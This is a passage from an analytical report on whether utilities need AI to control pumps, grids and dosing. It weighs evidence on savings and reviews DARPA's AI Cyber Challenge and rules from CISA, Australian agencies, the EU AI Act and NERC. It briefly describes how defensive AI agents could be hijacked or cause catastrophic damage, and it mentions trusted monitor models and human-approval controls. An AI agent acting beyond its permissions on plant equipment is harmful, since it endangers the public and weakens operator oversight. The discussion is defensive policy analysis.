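Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $10 million a year on electricity for its pumps. A controller with fixed rules would save $1 million, AI advice to the operators would save $1.3 million, and an AI system in control of the pumps would save $1.5 million. A ban on all AI would cost the company $0.5 million a year, rather than the $1.5 million a vendor would advertise, because the company could still use the fixed-rule controller. A ban on AI control alone would cost $0.2 million a year, because the operators could still use AI advice.

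### Gains measured against what?

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained a neural network to predict the output of American wind farms 36 hours ahead (*Machine learning can boost the value of wind energy*, 2019). The predictions let the farms promise deliveries to the grid a day in advance, which raised the value of their electricity by roughly 20% compared with promising nothing. Wind farms already used weather-based forecasts, and the gain over those was presumably smaller.

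Google has used AI both to advise on and to control the cooling plants of its data centres. In 2016 an AI system recommended settings and staff applied them. According to DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), the staff found this too much effort, so a later version set the equipment itself, within limits that the local control system checked separately. The plants then used about 30% less energy than before. Google had reported savings of up to 40% from the version that only gave advice. The two figures come from different trials and can't be compared directly, but they give no sign that control saved more energy than advice. Control clearly saved the operators time. Google was measuring its own product, but it also paid for the electricity, so it had a reason to measure the savings accurately.

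Claims about maintenance are often harder to assess. ITWeb's *Why ROI in the age of electricity relies on three Rs* puts the reduction in downtime from predictive maintenance at 35% to 50%, but it cites no source and doesn't describe how the utilities maintained their equipment before. A company that used to wait for its pumps to break might gain that much, while one that already had vibration sensors with a fixed alarm would gain less. In both cases a technician does the repair, and the model never has to operate the pump.

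Leak detection is similar. Water companies can already measure the flow into a district at night, when customers use little, and treat a rise as a sign of a leak. Suppose a district normally takes 5 cubic metres an hour at 3 a.m. and the alarm sounds at 8. A leak of 2 cubic metres an hour would not trigger it. A model that allows for the weather and the day of the week might detect the leak. If it did so 30 days before anyone saw a wet road, it would save 1,440 cubic metres of water, though a crew would still have to find the pipe and dig it up.

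Inspection and early fault detection are among the most mature uses of AI at American power companies, according to T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*. Deloitte, which sells advice on such projects, surveyed 60 investor-owned utilities in April 2026. All of them were testing or using traditional AI, and 38% were testing or using AI agents. Only 3% had both fully integrated their planning for storms and other shocks and adopted a company-wide strategy for measuring the value of that planning. The survey is therefore good evidence that utilities want AI, but it gives little indication of how much they benefit from it.

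Outsiders often cannot find out how much utilities use AI. Connecticut's attorney general said in October 2026 that utilities there use AI but that the extent is not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). New York's regulator, which thinks AI may bring net benefits "in some instances", has ordered utilities to report on their use of it twice a year (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026).

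### Planning the grid and easing the load

Grid planners may have a lot to gain from AI that doesn't control any equipment. Before a large data centre can connect, engineers must study how it would affect the grid, which can take months or years. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory says AI can run these studies "literally in minutes", according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. He adds that operators now examine only a handful of the billions of situations that could arise. Hamann was describing his own teams' work in a speech. Faster studies also would not shorten the time it takes to build a new line. But engineers could use the AI to pick out the worrying cases and check those with the slower physics-based methods, without connecting the AI to a circuit breaker.

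Pacific Northwest National Laboratory plans to test AI that would help operators respond to hurricanes, wildfires and attacks. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* quotes one of the laboratory's engineers as wanting to "augment human oversight". Here too, the AI would advise operators, and there are no results yet.

In a British trial in December 2025, software from the start-up Emerald AI did need control. It cut a data centre's energy use by more than a third in under a minute during a simulated grid shortage, while protecting the most important computing jobs. The figures come from the *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026) by National Grid Partners, which has invested in Emerald AI. No one could reschedule that many jobs by hand so quickly. But load shedding can begin within five seconds of a large shortage if nothing responds, so software that takes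 most of a minute could not replace batteries. For slower shortages, grid operators already pay factories to switch off. A rule for utilities might not cover the Emerald software, because it controls the data centre's computers, not the grid's equipment.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Security is also an argument for integrating AI. If attackers use AI to find flaws in minutes, utilities that refuse to use it for defense may fall behind. Software suppliers can do much of that defensive work before anyone installs the software in a plant.

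In a two-year DARPA contest that ended in August 2025, seven teams built AI systems that found and repaired software flaws without human help. Such a system searches the code for a flaw, then proves the flaw is real by producing an input that triggers it, such as one that crashes the program. It then writes a patch, rebuilds the program, and checks that the input no longer triggers the flaw and that the program still passes its ordinary tests.

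In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. Between them, the seven competing AI systems found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems in the final took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. Some older accounts give 70 planted flaws, a number DARPA has since corrected.

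The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 such flaws and 11 patches. A later analysis, *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), counts 25, of which the teams patched 12.

Some of this success is due to conventional tools. Zhang and colleagues judge that "foundational techniques" could have solved roughly half of the planted flaws. They presumably mean established methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. The systems also fixed many flaws that those techniques could not, so AI did help, but less than the 86% figure suggests.

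The systems have been harder to use outside the contest. All seven teams published their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues report in *OSS-CRS* that it was still "largely unusable" to anyone else more than half a year later. The winning system needed more than 20 rented machines in a cloud environment that no longer existed. After Chin and colleagues adapted it to run elsewhere, it found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight open-source projects.

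Finding flaws without fixing them can burden the people who maintain the software. The curl project, whose software moves data across the internet, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-written reports, many describing unconfirmed flaws, overwhelmed its reviewers. The contest's systems avoid this problem by proving each flaw and supplying a patch, though the patches sometimes failed.

### A patch is not a repair

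A patch protects a plant only after somebody installs it. Patching software in American healthcare takes 491 days on average, according to an official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. Suppose writing the patch takes 30 of those days, and testing and installing it take the other 461. An AI system that wrote the patch in 45 minutes would shorten the total by only about 6%.

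Utilities have similar delays, because engineers must check that new software works with old equipment, and a waterworks can't stop pumping while they test it. Writing in POWER, Simonovich of Siemens Energy expects patches to arrive more often and manufacturers to stop supporting more of their older products. He wants companies to write, test and install patches faster, and to rely on firewalls, divided networks and backups where no patch is available. If suppliers release patches faster, utilities that are slow to install them could be at greater risk for a while, because attackers can use AI to work back from a patch to the flaw it fixed, as exploit_agent did.

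AI could shorten part of the delay by testing each patch on a copy of the plant's software. The AI wouldn't need control of the plant for this either. An engineer could then install the patch during planned maintenance.

### Responding in minutes

The work of detecting intruders and shutting them out has to happen on the utility's own network. *Cloud of War*, by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, argues that infrastructure operators are falling far behind in AI and that attackers will keep exploiting them unless they get AI defences soon. Its outlook is optimistic if they do, partly because large operators have more computing power than their attackers.

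The main figures for the benefits of AI in cyber defence come from IBM. Companies that make heavy use of both AI and automation in security contain a data breach 80 days sooner, on average, and save about $1.9 million per breach compared with companies that use neither. Some of the gain may come from conventional automation, and some from the bigger security teams that companies with advanced tools tend to have. Data breaches, such as the theft of a customer database, are also a poor model for attacks that disrupt physical equipment, such as stopping a pump.

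The American Security Project has weaker evidence on attackers. It counts more than 21 million downloads of AI-assisted hacking tools in six months, but acknowledges that security experts often use the same tools to test their own systems. It also concedes that a defensive agent with broad permissions and little supervision could do catastrophic damage if it went wrong, and that an adversary might hijack one.

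That risk depends on what the defender's AI is allowed to do. A model that looks for intruders needs only a copy of the network's traffic, which the plant can send through a one-way link. An agent that locks a suspicious account or disconnects an office laptop can act within seconds, and a mistake loses somebody an hour's work. If it disconnects a PLC by mistake, the operators may lose control of a treatment line. A utility could let AI act alone on office systems and require a person's approval for actions on plant systems. The Australian Signals Directorate gives similar advice in GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). It expects agents to become a "force multiplier" for defenders, but wants organisations to begin with low-risk uses and keep human approval for high-impact actions.

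Simple rules also work better in a plant than in an office. A PLC usually communicates with the same few machines every day, so a fixed list of permitted connections can block most others. The controllers in Minnesota did not need AI to protect them either.

### Security as a way to adopt faster

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, wants better security so that AI agents are adopted sooner. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood argue that legitimate security fears are holding back companies and government agencies, and that good standards would speed up adoption. They propose security standards for AI developers, guidance for organisations that use agents, and funding for research into making agents reliable.

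They describe the danger much as AI's critics do. They write that current defences against hijacking "are not robust" and that human approval is slow, expensive and vulnerable to automation bias. They prefer technical controls: minimal access to data, isolation, logs that nobody can alter, and small trusted models that monitor larger ones and refer suspicious actions to people.

Khlaaf and Milanov could agree with most of this. The two sides disagree about what to do until the controls are good enough. If an office agent fails while an organisation is still learning to secure it, the organisation will probably lose data or money, whereas the same failure in an agent that sets a chlorine dose could make people ill. Crovitz and colleagues write mainly about companies, government agencies and the armed forces, and their argument is much stronger for office agents than for agents that control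 plant equipment.

Utilities may also lose less by waiting than other companies would. In the National Grid Partners survey, 84% of utilities said they take more than a year to move from a pilot to full use. A utility could spend that year running an AI controller in advice-only mode and comparing its recommendations with what the operators did. It would then lose little time if it later decided to let the AI take over.

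### Utilities with nobody to spare

The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, most of them small. Crichton and colleagues found that small providers lack money and skilled staff, and that their older equipment often produces too little usable data to train a model. They still concluded that such providers "can ill afford to be left behind" in using AI for cyber defence. Microsoft, which sells both AI and security services, funded the workshop behind that conclusion. But the staff shortage is hard to dispute, and a town with one water operator has no one to watch its network at night.

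Detection software doesn't remove the need for that person. If a monitor examines 50,000 events a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will produce 50 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, they would take more than eight hours to check. A large utility can give that job to a security team, but in a small town it would fall to the operator, who would probably soon stop checking the alarms.

Using AI for advice has a related problem. Human approval protects a plant when the operator knows enough to recognise a bad suggestion, but a utility that buys an AI assistant because its last experienced operator has retired relies on the assistant for the knowledge needed to check its advice. Larger companies also struggle to check AI systems. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an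 AI system read, what it did and why".

Crichton and colleagues suggest buying AI defence as a service, so that the supplier's specialists handle the alarms. This is probably the best use of AI for a small utility, but hundreds of towns might then share one supplier, so each plant should keep the service behind a one-way link. Utilities can also share staff. American power companies already have a scheme for helping one another after cyberattacks, and Crichton and colleagues want more such arrangements. A visiting engineer who took a town's controllers off the internet would help the town more than a monitor that reported each break-in, and the town would have nothing to supervise afterwards.

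### Which benefits need control?

| Benefit | Must the AI control anything? | What gives part of the benefit without AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand and wind power | No | Weather-based and statistical forecasts |
| Maintenance and inspection | No | Fixed alarms, regular inspections |
| Finding leaks | No | Night-flow alarms |
| Planning the grid | No | Slower physics-based studies |
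| Finding and patching software flaws | No | Fuzzing, human reviewers |
| Detecting intruders | No | Lists of permitted connections |
| Shutting intruders out within minutes | Yes, but mostly accounts and office computers | Fixed blocking rules, staff on call |
| Cutting a data centre's demand quickly | Yes, but the customer's computers | Batteries, agreements with factories |
| Continuous adjustment of dosing, pumping or cooling | Yes, for the full gain | Fixed-rule controllers, occasional AI advice |

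Only the last row requires AI to control a utility's own physical equipment. AI control is most useful when the right setting keeps changing, a fixed rule predicts it badly, and people can't keep up. Hwaseong may meet all three conditions when a storm muddies the river. AI control would be little better than an ordinary PLC at a plant fed by a deep well, where the water hardly changes from month to month.

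## What do governments allow and require?

CISA and its partner agencies advise utilities to check whether an established technology already meets their needs before considering AI. A water plant fed by a deep well could cite this advice as support for leaving AI out, but no law requires utilities to follow it. Western governments have mostly issued voluntary guidance on AI in power and water. The main binding rules either set conditions for using AI or apply to all software, though some governments forbid products from particular countries.

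### Advice on AI in industrial equipment

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is firmest about language models, which the agencies say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their stated reason is that these models invent facts and may not be reliable enough. The agencies list prompt injection separately, as a cybersecurity risk. A more accurate model would therefore weaken their reason for this advice, even if hackers could hijack it just as easily.

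It is not obvious what counts as a safety decision. The agencies define safety as physical safety and mention systems that deliver chemicals, so setting a chlorine dose probably qualifies. An assistant that tells a grid operator which alarm to handle first doesn't make the decision, but it can influence the operator who does. The dosing models at Hwaseong control a chemical directly, but they are not language models.

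The agencies give different advice for models like those. They say utilities should "limit" AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, which is weaker than telling them to avoid it. They accept that AI will sometimes update control logic itself, and in that case they want safety thresholds, readings from other sensors and points at which a person can step in. They also want the plant to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control, and its managers to decide in advance how poor the AI's output must get before they switch. A plant run like Hwaseong could meet these conditions without giving up its AI.

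The agencies also tell utilities to demand that vendors let them switch AI features off, and to ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. Vendors should say where they host their models and report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A large power company can probably negotiate these terms, but a town with one water operator may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

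The agencies concede several points that an opponent of AI could use. International AI standards are mostly designed for IT, and AI may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires. The agencies also leave open whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial use. Geer would conclude that people must not trust the algorithm, but the agencies recommend that utilities test AI, log its decisions and keep people involved, with the aim of "a balanced integration".

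Both worked examples in the advice concern predictive maintenance, where the AI only makes recommendations. In one, a fictional company uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early. An example in which AI controlled a pump would have been a much harder test of the advice.

### Advice on agents

The guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners seems stricter at first. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Taken literally, this would stop an agent from setting a chlorine dose, and it is close to the AI Now Institute's advice on infrastructure.

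Yet in the same introduction, the agencies report that AI agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical work. The agencies name no operator or system, so their claim is as hard to assess as Ewbank's. If it is true, some organisations are already doing what the agencies advise against.

The detailed recommendations are also less strict than the introduction. The agencies suggest giving agents more independence in stages. They recommend that several agents agree before an action with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve when the stakes are high. An organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks would need neither procedure. The conclusion recommends "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which implies that riskier ones may follow. Most likely, the agencies expect organisations to go further and want them to do so carefully.

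The agencies wrote this guidance for IT environments and refer readers with industrial equipment to the December guidance for governance advice. An engineer asking whether an agent may operate a pump will therefore find "only low-risk tasks" in one document and "limit active control" in the other.

Like the AI Now Institute, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners think nobody can yet show these systems to be secure. They write that gaps in current tests can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. The AI Now Institute sees this as a reason to wait, but the agencies advise starting small, expecting unexpected behaviour and putting resilience ahead of efficiency until standards mature. The agencies set no date or test for maturity, so a utility has to judge for itself when to give an agent more authority.

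Neither document is legally binding. CISA and its partners state that all actions taken under their document "are voluntary". A court or an insurer might still treat the advice as a measure of reasonable care after an accident.

### What the EU counts as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is binding. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but none of its bans concerns infrastructure. The bans legislators added in July 2026 cover sexual images made without consent and child abuse material. The Act does not cover systems built solely for military use.

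The Act allows suppliers to sell AI systems for high-risk uses, including infrastructure, if they meet certain conditions. The list of these uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must manage risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and protect the AI against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. For infrastructure, the supplier normally checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor.

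These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In the meantime, the EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires larger power, water and communications companies to manage risks to their networks, whether or not they use AI, in member states that have written it into national law.

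Some AI systems will be exempt from the new duties for much longer. A supplier that sells the first unit of a dosing system in November 2027 can still sell identical units in 2029 without meeting those duties. The exemption ends only if the supplier significantly changes the design or, for systems that public authorities use, in August 2030. The rule spares suppliers from certifying old products again, but it could discourage them from redesigning a product to fix a security weakness.

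The phrase "safety component" matters more than the date because it determines which systems the duties will cover. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Some examples from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* appear below.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
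|---|---|---|
| Water | AI pressure sensor; prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts; outage warnings; assistants that make recommendations |
| Gas | No example | Predictive maintenance for pipelines |
| Digital infrastructure | Fire alarm control in a data centre | Handling of trouble tickets; network optimisation |

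The line between high-risk and other systems is hard to draw, even for the Commission. It treats anomaly detection on the grid as high-risk when the AI supports decisions about critical functions, but not when the AI flags anomalies for an operator to check. In a control room, the same program could do both. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, which makes the second example harder to explain.

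The European Commission mainly considers malfunctions. It leaves out a system that warns of power cuts, partly because a false warning does not itself cause a power cut. But an attacker who controlled the warnings could persuade operators to switch loads unnecessarily, or hide a real problem. The Commission also leaves out an AI system that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, because it finds no direct link between the system and the harm, though it accepts that errors could affect the grid's stability.

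A learned controller for chlorine seems to meet the definition, because its failure could make people ill. But the European Union says that systems intended solely for automation or for improving performance have no safety function, and the supplier states what a system is for. A vendor could describe the controller as a way to save chemicals. The vendor of the agent in the earlier scenario, which reads fault reports and changes telephone network settings, could describe it as a tool for trouble tickets and network optimisation, both of which the Commission excludes. A regulator could reply that a failure would still endanger people.

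A utility's size may also affect whether its AI system counts as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, explains that a system is high-risk in this category only if the government has designated its user as a "critical entity". The same system would not qualify in a waterworks without that status. Small-town utilities seem the least likely to have it, and they also have the fewest people to check the AI.

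The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) may still change. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will only interpret the AI Act, so the courts may have to decide difficult cases.

### American grid and water rules

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and fines for breaking them can exceed $1 million per violation per day. NERC wrote its security standards for computers in general and not for AI.

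Whether the NERC CIP standards, North America's cybersecurity rules for the power grid, apply to an AI system depends largely on how fast it could do damage. They cover a device if its failure or misuse could harm the operation of the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. An AI system that could open circuit breakers would meet this test, so its owner would have to restrict access and track changes to its software. These requirements might be hard to apply to a model that kept learning after installation. A system that forecasts next week's demand would usually fall outside the test, because a bad forecast takes longer to cause trouble. An assistant that advises operators during an emergency is harder to classify, since an operator could act on bad advice within a minute.

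NERC also requires certified people at the desks from which companies run the grid in real time. This keeps humans in the control room but does not require them to approve every command, and protective relays have always acted without human approval.

These standards don't cover most local power lines, and water systems have no comparable standards. A 2018 federal law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and to certify to the EPA that they have done so. Braham is too small for the requirement to apply.

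Montana is unusual in having a law specifically about AI that controls infrastructure. Its Right to Compute Act (2025) allows such systems but requires whoever deploys one to write a risk-management policy.

### Bans on foreign suppliers

Governments have been much more willing to ban a supplier than a technology. In January 2025 Taiwan's digital ministry said that government agencies and critical infrastructure should not use DeepSeek's AI because it endangered national information security. Operators were still free to use another company's AI for the same job.

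Other restrictions cover equipment through which a supplier could reach an AI system or the grid. Since May 2025, Lithuania has barred suppliers from countries it considers a security threat, including China, from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery installations. Britain has ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. China also restricts American companies, and in 2023 it told operators of its critical information infrastructure to stop buying memory chips from Micron.

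CISA and its partners give a milder version of this advice, warning utilities that foreign suppliers may have to obey their own governments. Lithuania's law is the best targeted of these measures because it removes the kind of remote access that worried Ruter about its Chinese bus, whatever the supplier's intentions. Banning a brand gives less protection because it doesn't stop prompt injection or an intruder who takes over a trusted supplier's updates.

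### Is there an outright ban?

None of these rules forbids AI, whoever makes it, from controlling a civilian system.

| Rule | What it forbids | What it requires | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners, 2025 | Nothing, but advises against language models making safety decisions | Nothing, but recommends human oversight and a fallback without AI | No |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, 2026 | Nothing, but advises against all except low-risk tasks | Nothing, but recommends narrow permissions and human approval | No |
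| EU AI Act | No use in infrastructure | Risk management, records, oversight and security for safety components | Yes, from December 2027 |
| NERC standards | No type of AI | Access controls, records of software changes, certified operators | Yes |
| Montana, 2025 | No type of AI | A risk-management policy | Yes |
| Taiwan, 2025 | DeepSeek's AI | Nothing further | For government agencies; less clear for private operators |
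| Lithuania, 2025 | Remote control by suppliers from certain countries | Nothing further | Yes |

Some jurisdiction could still have a ban that few outsiders would notice, such as one in a city's purchasing rules or in the licence of a single nuclear plant.

Engineering standards can also keep AI out without a law. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the international standard that defines safety integrity levels, marks the use of AI to correct faults in safety software as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. An engineer who wants to use it there has to justify the choice. The restriction covers only the equipment that shuts a process down, so AI can still run the process.

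A legislator who wanted a complete ban would first have to define AI. CISA and its partners use a definition broad enough to cover a PLC's fixed rules and some safety instrumented systems. A ban that used this definition could outlaw the separate cut-out that stops a chlorine overdose.
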